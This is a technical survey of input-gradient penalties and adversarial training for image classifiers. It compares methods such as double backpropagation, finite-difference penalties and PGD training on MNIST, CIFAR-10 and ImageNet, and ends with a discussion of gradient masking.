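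The linear classifier from the earlier worked example, with w = (3, −1, 0.5) and a margin of 3, makes it possible to compare the approximation with the truth. At that margin the logistic loss rises by only 0.047 per unit of margin lost. An l∞ attack with ε = 0.5 takes 2.25 off the margin, so the approximation predicts a rise of 0.107, from 0.049 to 0.155. The true worst-case loss is 0.387. The approximation works well for small budgets and badly for large ones:

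| ε (l∞) | Margin under attack | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.775 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.155 | 0.387 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.262 | 1.701 |

In the last row, the attacker has changed the classifier's answer. The estimate doesn't show this, because it is far below 0.693, the loss of an example on the boundary. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, the estimate is always too low because the loss gets steeper as the margin shrinks, and the estimate uses only the gradient at the original input. The relative error is largest for examples that the classifier gets right with confidence. An example with a margin of −1, which is already misclassified, would have an estimated loss of 2.96 under the ε = 0.5 attack and a true loss of 3.29.

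For p = 2, Lyu and colleagues also worked out the next term in the expansion, which depends on the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input. They approximated the Hessian by the outer product of the gradient with itself, which gave an extra term of (ε²/2)‖∇ₓL‖₂². This is approximately ε²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries. Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε in each pixel produces the same expression. They therefore saw p = 2 as approximately averaging the loss over such noise, and took this as further support for choosing it.

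The resemblance is weaker than it looks. Random noise has no first-order effect on average, because it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. The first-order term, ε‖∇ₓL‖₂, exists only because the attacker chooses the direction, and it is larger than the second-order term when ε is small. The attacker's ε is the length of the whole perturbation, whereas noise with standard deviation ε in each of 784 pixels has a typical length of 28ε. The approximation to the Hessian is also poor for confident predictions. With the l2 attack in the worked example, the true second-order term is 0.058 and the approximate one is 0.003.

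### Training on the perturbed input

In practice, Lyu and colleagues didn't compute the penalty at all. For each batch of training examples, their method does the following:

1. Run backpropagation on the original inputs to get ∇ₓL.
2. Convert the gradient into the worst perturbation δ with the closed formula.
3. Take an ordinary training step on x + δ with the original label, treating δ as a constant.

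The first step adds an extra backpropagation pass, so training takes roughly twice as long. Minimising the penalty directly would require differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights.

The procedure differs from the formula because it uses the Taylor expansion only to choose δ, then computes the network's actual loss at x + δ. In the worked example, the procedure chooses exactly the worst direction, so it would train on the true loss of 0.387 rather than the estimate of 0.155. In a deep network, the chosen direction is not guaranteed to be the worst, because the network is only roughly linear.

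Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, worked out how training on perturbed inputs relates to an explicit penalty. Their general objective, DataGrad, is the loss plus λ times a penalty on the input gradient. They approximate the penalty's contribution to the weight update by

(λ/φ) · [∇θL(x + φv) − ∇θL(x)],

where v is the perturbation's direction and φ is a small step. The update also includes the ordinary term ∇θL(x). If λ = φ, the two terms at the clean input cancel, and what remains is a training step on the perturbed input alone, as in Lyu's procedure. If λ is half of φ, the update is an even mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. The match depends on φ being small, so it becomes looser at the budgets that attackers use.

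Training may treat δ as a constant if δ is a true maximiser, even though the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* by proving a result like Danskin's theorem. Ororbia and colleagues objected that the neglected term is generally not zero when the attacker uses the whole budget. This is mistaken for a true maximiser, because the worst δ then moves along the edge of the budget as the weights change, and at a maximum no small movement along that edge changes the loss to first order. The neglected term matters only to the extent that a one-step perturbation falls short of the true maximum.

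### Accuracy on ordinary images

Both the 2015 paper and the work it builds on were at least as interested in ordinary test error as in attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on an even mixture of clean and FGSM-perturbed digits, minimising

α L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) L(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), y)

with α = 0.5. They used a Maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Lyu and colleagues applied their own method to the same kind of network with p = 2. They had picked ε = 1 by validation on a simpler network, and for CIFAR-10 they scaled it up to about 2 because the images have more values. The test errors were:

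| Network and data | No adversarial training | p = ∞ | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout, MNIST | 0.94% | 0.84% | 0.78% |
| Convolutional Maxout, MNIST | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| Small convolutional Maxout, CIFAR-10 | 12.93% | not tested | 12.28% |

The 0.84% is Goodfellow's result, and the other adversarial results are Lyu's. Each test set has 10,000 images, so the convolutional network's error count on MNIST fell from 45 to 39, and p = 2 gave two fewer errors than p = ∞. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The drop from 94 errors to 78 is larger, but changes to the network and the stopping rule could produce a similar drop. Goodfellow and colleagues later enlarged their network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and stopped training according to the error on adversarial validation images. Over five runs with p = ∞, the average error was 0.782%. Without adversarial training,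 the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%.

Other experiments gave no support to p = 2 as the better regulariser. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived nearly the same method from robust optimisation. They trained networks against all three budgets:

| Training | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 90.79% |
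| l1 budget | 99.16% | 91.11% |
| l2 budget | 99.28% | 91.04% |
| l∞ budget | 99.33% | 91.36% |

Here l∞ came first on both datasets, though again by small margins. All these experiments suggest that mild adversarial training can slightly improve accuracy on small image datasets, probably because it discourages overfitting, but they give no good reason to choose one norm over another.

### Robustness to noise

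Lyu and colleagues described their models as highly robust, but they tested them only against Gaussian noise. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3 to every pixel and measured the error again:

| Network and data | Training | No noise | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout, MNIST | ordinary | 0.94% | 1.14% | 2.42% |
| | p = 2 | 0.78% | 0.83% | 1.29% |
| Convolutional Maxout, MNIST | ordinary | 0.45% | 0.76% | 20.17% |
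| | p = 2 | 0.39% | 0.44% | 14.36% |
| Convolutional Maxout, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 13.08% | 13.37% | 16.88% |
| | p = 2 | 12.28% | 12.81% | 16.80% |

Gradient training helped in every case, though hardly at all on CIFAR-10 with the stronger noise. But a network that resists noise can still have almost no resistance to attack. The ordinary Maxout network had an error rate of only 2.42% under the stronger noise, which has a typical length of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 in the l2 norm. When Goodfellow's team attacked the same kind of network with FGSM at ε = 0.25, a perturbation of length 7 at most, the error rate was 89.4%. The 2015 experiments therefore don't show how much protection Lyu's training gave against attacks.

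### Are adversarial examples rare?

The noise tests are part of Lyu and colleagues' argument about why adversarial examples seldom occur naturally if they lie so close to ordinary images. Suppose that an image changes class when it moves a distance a in one particular direction, and that natural Gaussian noise with standard deviation s is added to each of its d pixels. The noise has a typical total length of s√d, but its component in any single direction has a standard deviation of only s. If the total length equals a, the component in that particular direction would have to be √d standard deviations from its mean to change the class. For MNIST that is 28 standard deviations, which in practice never happens.

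They checked this reasoning on simple softmax classifiers. For each training image that the classifier got right, they moved along the gradient until the classification became wrong, and recorded the distance. For the classifier with the least weight decay, the average distance was 0.274. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is too faint to see and has a typical length of 0.28. The noise raised the test error by 0.07 percentage points, close to the 0.04 that a version of their model had predicted. The error rose because some images lie much closer to the boundary than average. The model was less reliable for stronger noise. At a standard deviation of 0.3, it predicted an error of 25%, but the actual error was 40%, because the model accounted for only the most dangerous direction for each image and left out errors caused by noise in other directions.

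Lyu, Huang and Liang concluded that warnings about adversarial examples seemed somewhat overcautious, because such examples should be rare in natural data and negligible compared with a model's ordinary errors. This is reasonable for a camera with a noisy sensor, but not for an attacker, who can choose the perturbation. Random noise of length about 0.28 caused 7 additional errors per 10,000 images, while a step of the same length along the gradient would be enough to change the classification of a typical image. The attacker's advantage over random noise is the same factor of √d that makes accidental adversarial examples so unlikely, and it grows with the size of the image.

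### Earlier and parallel methods

The idea of penalising the loss's input gradient was 24 years old when Lyu's team used it, though they believed theirs was the first general method for doing so in complex models. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) introduced double backpropagation, which adds a term to the training loss to reduce the change in a network's output when its input changes slightly. They wanted better accuracy on new characters and weren't concerned with attackers.

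Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first tried to clean the attacked images before classifying them. They trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to turn adversarial digits back into the originals, and it corrected at least 90% of the errors. But an attacker who knows about the autoencoder can treat it and the classifier as a single network, which was easier to attack than the classifier alone. For their smallest classifier, adding the autoencoder reduced the average distortion needed for an attack from 0.084 to 0.049.

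They then trained a Deep Contractive Network. They meant to penalise the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, but this took too much computation, so they penalised the sensitivity of each layer to the layer before it. The substitute is stricter than necessary, because it also penalises sensitivity in one layer that a later layer would cancel out. For the smallest classifier, the distortion needed for an attack rose from 0.084 to 0.107, and the clean error rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. Attacks still succeeded on every image. For a slightly larger network, training with Gaussian noise in all layers did almost as well as the penalty, with a distortion of 0.099 against 0.102 and the same clean error of 2.0%. The attack used an optimisation method called L-BFGS, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) points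 out that many stronger attacks have appeared since.

The other studies trained on one-step perturbations and tested the resulting networks against one-step attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for their original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while those made for the adversarially trained network fooled the original 40.9% of the time. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

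Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 altered MNIST images that all fooled their ordinary network. A network retrained with an l1 budget classified 34% of them correctly, compared with 77% for l2 and 80% for l∞. This is an easy test, because the attacks were aimed at a different set of weights. The retrained networks also did better than the ordinary one when FGSM attacked each network using that network's own gradients.

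Huang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST against l2 perturbations and attacked it with a step of length 1.5 along the gradient. It classified 96.3% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 90.7% for Goodfellow's method and 51.9% for ordinary training. All three scored above 99% on clean images. Their CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. With steps of length 0.5, an ordinary network scored 42.0% and their method 76.0%. But adding batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network, raised the ordinary network to 74.7% without any adversarial training. Batch normalisation isn't a defence, so such a large gain could mean that the single-step attack had become less effective, rather than that the network had become much safer.

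The experiments with DataGrad compared gradient penalties with weight penalties. Ororbia and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and attacked each one with FGSM, using its own gradients and ε = 0.1:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.0% | 10.8% |
| l1 penalty on the weights | 98.4% | 30.1% |
| l1 penalty on the input gradient | 98.8% | 83.7% |

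The l2 version of DataGrad did far worse. On attacks made for the unpenalised network, also with ε = 0.1, its best accuracy was 19.8%, compared with 94.3% for the l1 gradient penalty and 69.9% for strong l2 weight decay. This isn't good evidence against Lyu's choice of p = 2, because DataGrad's l2 version penalises the squared norm of the gradient. Its training perturbations are therefore proportional to the gradient and become tiny when the network is confident, whereas Lyu's method rescales every perturbation to length ε. The lack of rescaling probably also explains why the l2 attacks in these experiments did so little damage.

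Kaizhu Huang, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, later helped extend the method to a network's internal features. In *Manifold Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2018) model the features in the last hidden layer as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each class. They find the perturbation of length ε that changes this mixture most, and train the network to reduce the change in both the features and the predicted probabilities. Test error fell from 1.10% to 0.42% on MNIST and from 6.76% to 4.40% on CIFAR-10. These gains are larger than those of 2015, but the training also pulls each class's features together, which may account for part of the improvement.

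This time the researchers did test against attacks, but only two single-step ones, FGSM and the p = 2 step from the 2015 paper. Their method was the most robust overall under strong perturbations, except in one FGSM test, where a network trained on FGSM did better. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) judged the evidence for gradient penalties mixed and noted that they had not yet matched adversarial training with multi-step attacks.

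## Computing the penalty in a deep network

The penalised loss of Lyu, Huang and Liang, L + ε‖∇ₓL‖⋆, is hard to minimise directly because training must differentiate the input gradient with respect to the weights. They avoided this by training on a perturbed input. Double backpropagation differentiates the penalty exactly, and finite differences estimate the penalty from two values of the loss.

### Three training steps

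The procedures below handle one example under an l2 budget, with the l∞ version in brackets. The learning rate η sets the size of each weight update. Training on a perturbed input uses the input gradient only to choose the perturbation:

```
g ← ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)
δ ← ε · g / ‖g‖₂                  [l∞: ε · sign(g)]
treat δ as a constant
θ ← θ − η · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y)
```

The last line differentiates the loss at the perturbed input and omits the way δ depends on the weights.

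Double backpropagation, Drucker and Le Cun's method, differentiates the penalty itself:

```
loss ← L(θ, x, y)
g ← ∇ₓ loss, keeping a record of the computation
penalty ← ‖g‖₂                    [l∞: ‖g‖₁]
θ ← θ − η · ∇θ(loss + ε · penalty)
```

The backward pass that produces g is a chain of multiplications and additions, so the software can backpropagate through it too. This gives second derivatives of the loss, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. The software doesn't have to build the full table of them, because the penalty is a single number. The method uses only a linear approximation of the loss around x. The network never processes a perturbed image, so the actual loss away from x doesn't affect training.

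Chris Finlay and Adam Oberman, in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid second derivatives by measuring how much the loss rises over a short step of length h:

```
g ← ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)
d ← g / ‖g‖₂                      [l∞: sign(g) / √N, for N input values]
treat d as a constant             (if g = 0, set d = 0)
slope ← [L(θ, x + h·d, y) − L(θ, x, y)] / h
θ ← θ − η · ∇θ[L(θ, x, y) + λ · slope²]
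```

The last line differentiates two ordinary losses, one at x and one a short distance away. The slope between them approximates ‖g‖₂, or ‖g‖₁/√N in the l∞ version. A CIFAR-10 image has N = 3,072 input values, so the squared slope in the l∞ version is 3,072 times smaller than the squared l1 norm, which matters when comparing λ between papers.

The costs are as follows, counting each forward or backward trip through the network as one pass:

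| Training step | Passes | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 |
| Perturbed input | 4 | about 2 |
| Double backpropagation | 5 | 2.5 (Swin transformer, ImageNet) |
| Finite differences | 5 | 2.5 (CIFAR-10), 1.6 to 1.7 (ImageNet) |
| Adversarial training with PGD-3 | 8 | 3.9 (Swin transformer, ImageNet) |

Finite differences and double backpropagation need the same number of passes, but some of double backpropagation's passes are slower because they compute second derivatives. Finlay and Oberman found finite differences about 10% faster on networks sized for MNIST and 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

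The linear classifier from the earlier example, with w = (3, −1, 0.5) and a margin of 3, shows how the methods differ. Under an l2 budget of 0.5, training on the perturbed input adds 0.172 to the loss, which is the exact increase the attack causes. Double backpropagation adds ε‖g‖₂ = 0.076. Finite differences, with the slope unsquared and multiplied by ε, add 0.077 if h = 0.01 and 0.172 if h = 0.5. When h equals ε, this version is the same as training on the perturbed input. The step length therefore determines how much of the loss's curvature enters the penalty.

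Finlay and Oberman see this as an advantage of finite differences, because robustness requires an accurate linear approximation as well as a small gradient. But they set h to 0.01, while an 8/255 attack on a CIFAR-10 image can have an l2 length of 1.74, so they measure curvature over less than a hundredth of that distance.

Squaring the slope follows from assuming a different attacker, one who maximises the increase in loss minus ‖δ‖²/(2c) instead of facing a hard limit on ‖δ‖. In the worst direction, a perturbation of size s raises the loss by about s‖g‖⋆, so the attacker's objective is about s‖g‖⋆ − s²/(2c). This is largest at s = c‖g‖⋆, where it equals (c/2)‖g‖⋆². As in the l2 version of DataGrad, the squared penalty therefore has little effect on examples whose gradients are already small.

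### When penalties and adversarial training agree

For small enough budgets, a gradient penalty and adversarial training are the same thing. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show this for Goodfellow's even mixture of clean and attacked examples:

½[L(x) + L(x + δ)] ≈ ½[L(x) + L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖⋆] = L(x) + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖⋆

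The penalty has weight ε/2 because only half of the mixture comes from attacked examples. Training on attacked examples alone gives a weight of ε, as in Lyu's formula.

Lyu and colleagues had used this connection but had not compared the two methods experimentally. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared them by training a series of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with l1 and l2 gradient penalties, one-step attacks under l∞ and l2 budgets, and seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. The curves of accuracy against vulnerability nearly coincided for all these methods. The average size of a network's input gradient predicted its vulnerability almost regardless of the training method.

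The choice between l1 and l2 penalties hardly mattered either. The two norms of the gradient stayed almost exactly proportional across the networks, so reducing one also reduced the other. This suggests that Lyu's preference for p = 2 did little harm, at least for small perturbations.

In this comparison, though, the attacker could change each value by only 0.5% of the pixel range. That is about 1.3/255, roughly a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. A first-order formula should work best for such small perturbations, so the agreement is little evidence that the formula is accurate at 8/255.

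The same paper explains why larger images tend to make networks more vulnerable. A unit with d inputs usually starts with weights of typical size 1/√d, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. An l∞ attacker moves each input by ε, which shifts the unit's output by about ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this growth rate for a wide class of untrained ReLU networks. Goodfellow's linear argument predicted growth proportional to d because it treated the size of the weights as fixed.

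In networks trained on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as many as 256 pixels a side, the l1 norm of the gradient still grew with √d, where d is the number of input values, though strong enough regularisation removed the effect. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so by this rule the norm would be about seven times as large.

They also found that small gradients don't carry over well to new images. As training continued, the average gradient shrank on the training set but grew on the test set. Gradients measured on the training set can therefore overstate how well a penalty works.

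### An early test against attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested double backpropagation as a defence. They added λ‖∇ₓL‖₂² to the cross-entropy and trained convolutional networks on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on images of letters (notMNIST). They compared these with three alternatives:

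- an undefended network
- a network trained on an even mixture of clean and FGSM images with ε = 0.3
- defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the softened probabilities of the first

Each network was tested on FGSM images made for itself and for each of the others. At large perturbations, the penalised networks resisted images made for other networks better than any alternative. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the strength used in training. Combining it with the penalty gave the most robust network on SVHN. However, the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to images made from their own gradients, and those images fooled every other network equally well.

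Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that some of the successful attacks had turned one digit into another. They showed altered images to 11 people and asked for the two most plausible labels for each. For MNIST they used an attack that changes only a few pixels, and for SVHN a multi-step version of FGSM aimed at a chosen wrong label. In the table, a person is fooled if the attacker's label seems the most plausible one. The classifier's mistake is reasonable if the person finds that label plausible at all or can't recognise any digit.

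| Network | Person fooled: MNIST | Person fooled: SVHN | Mistake reasonable: MNIST | Mistake reasonable: SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |
| Undefended | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |

The penalised networks' mistakes made more sense to people, which suggests that an attacker had to change something meaningful in the image. But this was a small pilot study that didn't include adversarial training, and it used a variant of the penalty and much shorter training than the main experiments. The differences in unreasonable mistakes between the penalised and undefended networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08.

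Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty improved robustness at least as much as adversarial training. Their evidence came largely from single-step attacks made to fool other networks, and they had chosen λ partly by its performance against such attacks. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while their adversarial training nearly tripled it.

### Why the method fell out of favour

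Penalised networks did much worse against multi-step attacks computed on the networks themselves. In *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (2018), CIFAR-10 networks trained with a penalty on the cross-entropy gradient were only 2.6%, 0.7% and 0.4% accurate under a ten-step attack at three budgets. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) found that Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty worked well on MNIST up to an l∞ budget of 0.1 but quickly lost its effect at 0.2 and 0.3, which the paper attributed to the limited range of the Taylor approximation.

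In *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019) penalised the l1 norm of the gradient of each output, rather than of the loss. With this penalty alone, their three networks reached at best 46%, 6% and 30% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 0.3 on MNIST. With adversarial training, they reached 95.7%, 98.7% and 95.5%. Adding the penalty to adversarial training improved two of the networks by one or two points and made the third slightly worse.

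*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a stronger attack, and Finlay and Oberman used the worst result from four attacks on 1,000 images:

| Test on CIFAR-10 (l∞) | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 (*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation*) | 12.8% | 65.6% |
| Four attacks, 2/255 (Finlay and Oberman) | 81.5% | 83.2% |
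| Four attacks, 8/255 (Finlay and Oberman) | 41.3% | 54.0% |

Finlay and Oberman called their method competitive and put the shortfall at about 5 points, but in their own results it was 12.7 points at 8/255. Their network was faster to train, taking 5.2 hours compared with 12.1 for the adversarially trained one. Their network also had a clean accuracy of 91.0%, compared with 83.7% for the network trained at 8/255.

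On ImageNet, the l2 version of the penalty lowered the error at 2/255 from 90.2% to 52.8%, counting an answer as wrong only if the true label was missing from the network's top five. At 8/255 the error was still 95.9%. Training took 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for the undefended network. By 2020, the penalty seemed to be a less computationally intensive defence that protected well only against small perturbations.

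### A competitive result on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) challenged this judgement in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, using the l1 penalty and double backpropagation. Their main network was Swin-B, the base size of a family of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They trained it on clean ImageNet images for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and compared it with a network trained against three-step PGD at 4/255.

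| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| PGD-3 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD-3 training in 63% of the time per batch, with slightly better clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy was 4.5 points at 4/255 and much smaller at the lower budgets, although a network trained for those budgets might have done better. Against 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below 10 points for every budget up to 32/255.

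These are much stronger tests than those of 2017. AutoAttack includes attacks that don't use gradients, and doubling the number of steps in its gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 points.

On clean images, the two robust networks had the same average gradient, with an l2 norm of 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. But as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved each image towards its attacked version, the gradient grew faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one, so its loss ended up higher. The penalty controls the slope only at the clean image, while PGD training also penalises the loss further away. When they trained the adversarially trained network for one more epoch with the penalty applied at attacked images, its robust accuracy rose slightly, to 56.49%.

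A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 gave similar results. The penalty reached 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.8% and 42.1% for PGD-3 training. The comparison may favour the penalty, because the adversarially trained network has low clean accuracy for this budget, whereas Mądry's wider network had reached 87.3% in 2017.

### Why ReLU networks resist the penalty

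The 2024 objective closely resembles earlier ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the better results mainly to the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. Many of the earlier networks used ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, while vision transformers commonly use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape.

They tested this explanation on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that normally uses ReLU. Starting from a pretrained copy, they replaced its ReLUs with GELU or with SiLU, another smooth function. The replacement destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained it for three epochs and gave the ReLU version the same extra training. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with the penalty or with PGD-3:

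| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | PGD-3: clean | PGD-3: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the penalty and by only one or two with PGD-3.

Double backpropagation can miss ways of reducing the penalty when a network uses ReLU. Suppose a unit's output is ReLU(x + b), where b is an adjustable offset. The output's slope with respect to x is 1 if x + b is positive and 0 if it is negative. If x + b = 0.1, lowering b by 0.2 would reduce the slope to 0. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero, because a very small change in b does not affect the slope, so double backpropagation gives no signal to lower b. With SiLU, the same change in b lowers the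 slope smoothly from 0.55 to 0.45, and the derivative indicates which way to adjust b.

In a full ReLU network, double backpropagation can still reduce the penalty by shrinking weights, but it treats every unit as fixed in its current on or off state. An update that switches many units makes the input gradient jump in ways the calculation doesn't account for. This problem affects adversarial training much less, because adversarial training needs only first derivatives of the loss, and the loss has kinks but no jumps.

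In the experiment, the ReLU network's clean accuracy collapsed too, which suggests that training failed to find a good solution. The penalty can work with ReLU, as it did in Simon-Gabriel's networks at small budgets and in Finlay and Oberman's, which reached 41.3% accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with finite differences. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the same penalty strength for all three activations, and a weaker penalty might have suited ReLU better.

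Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested how smooth an activation should be by varying the sharpness of the bend in a family of smooth functions. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Standard GELU and SiLU bend more gently, with maximum second derivatives of about 0.8 and 0.5, and ReLU is the limit of an infinitely sharp bend. However, Yu and colleagues ran each setting once and used adversarial training throughout. The best range for a gradient penalty could be lower, since sharper bends make the input gradient change more abruptly.

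### Penalising the gradient's direction

The input gradients of robust networks look like outlines of the image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to produce robustness through this property alone, by training the gradient of a class's raw score to match the image's edges without restricting the gradient's size. Their Swin-B network reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 51.6% under attack for the l1 penalty and 0% for ordinary training.

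In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) extended the idea to several layers by aligning the gradient at each layer with that layer's own features. They report beating adversarial training by up to 15.2% under a strong gradient attack on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence, because they used a small network and attacked only images that all the compared networks had classified correctly. Alignment also fell sharply on new images, from an average cosine similarity of about 0.94 on the training set to 0.54 on the test set. Their theoretical argument covers only perturbations at right angles to the image. An l∞ attacker is not restricted to these and can still raise the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, whatever the gradient's direction.

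*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids input gradients. At each training step, the method computes a small set of directions to which the network responds strongly and penalises sensitivity along them. For images with 784 pixels, seven directions accounted for about two thirds of the adversarial effect. Training took less computation than three-step adversarial training, but multi-step training was substantially better at large perturbation budgets.

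### Choosing the settings

In theory, the l1 norm of the gradient is the penalty to use against an l∞ attacker, and the ImageNet result was obtained with it. Simon-Gabriel's experiments suggest that the l2 norm would work about as well at small budgets if its weight were √d times as large.

The formula sets the penalty's weight to ε, but a larger weight can work better in practice. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues multiplied the ordinary loss by 0.8 and the penalty by 1.2ε, a relative weight of 1.5ε, as if the attacker's budget were 6/255 instead of 4/255. When they changed the factors to 0.6 and 1.4ε and trained for another 30 epochs, robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

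The weight also has to use the same units as the network's input. Software usually normalises images by subtracting an average value and dividing by a standard deviation σ. A pixel change of ε then becomes ε/σ, so the penalty is (ε/σ)‖∇ₓL‖₁, with the gradient taken at the normalised input. For ImageNet, σ is about 0.225, so an ε of 4/255 (about 0.016) becomes 0.070. Using the unscaled ε would make the penalty 4.4 times too weak.

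The gradient's size changes sharply at the start of training, and a large early update can ruin even a smooth network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found it very important to use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the update for each parameter separately, and to start with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵. They also raised the penalty's weight gradually over the first five epochs.

Finally, they started both robust Swin-B networks from a model already trained on clean ImageNet images. This reduced training from 300 epochs to 100, or from roughly three weeks to one week on eight graphics processors.

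## When the one-step approximation breaks down

Gradient penalties and one-step attacks both rely on the gradient of the loss at the training input. If the loss curves sharply nearby, that gradient is a poor guide to the damage an attacker can do. For example, a perturbation δ to an input with a single value might raise its loss by 50δ². The gradient is then 100δ, which is zero at the original input, so the gradient penalty is zero too. Yet at δ = 0.2 the loss has risen by 2, enough to cut the probability of the correct label from 95% to about 13%.

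FGSM also fails on this input. The gradient is zero, so its sign is zero, and the attack leaves the input unchanged. Training on that input therefore does not expose the problem. The second-order term that Lyu's team considered also vanishes, because it depends only on the gradient. A random start avoids the problem here. At δ = 0.05, for example, the gradient is 5, and a step of 0.2, clipped to the budget, reaches the worst point.

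A gradient of exactly zero is rare in a network with thousands of inputs. But training can still flatten the loss only near the training inputs, since that is one way to reduce the penalty.

### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, weak attacks fail because the gradients are misleading, but the model remains vulnerable. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* why training on one-step attacks can produce it. The network's weights determine both how well it classifies an attacked input and which perturbation the attack finds. Training can therefore lower the loss on FGSM examples either by making the network robust to every perturbation within the budget or by bending the loss surface near the training inputs so that FGSM finds only weak perturbations.

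They found the second outcome in Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, after training on a variant of FGSM that steps towards the least likely class. These are its error rates with a budget of 16/256:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
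| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

A perturbation computed on another network did more harm to the adversarially trained network than one computed from its own gradients. A random step followed by a gradient step also did more harm than two gradient steps, so the first gradient was less useful than a random direction. The gradients pointed the wrong way, even though they were larger than the ordinary network's, with an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10.

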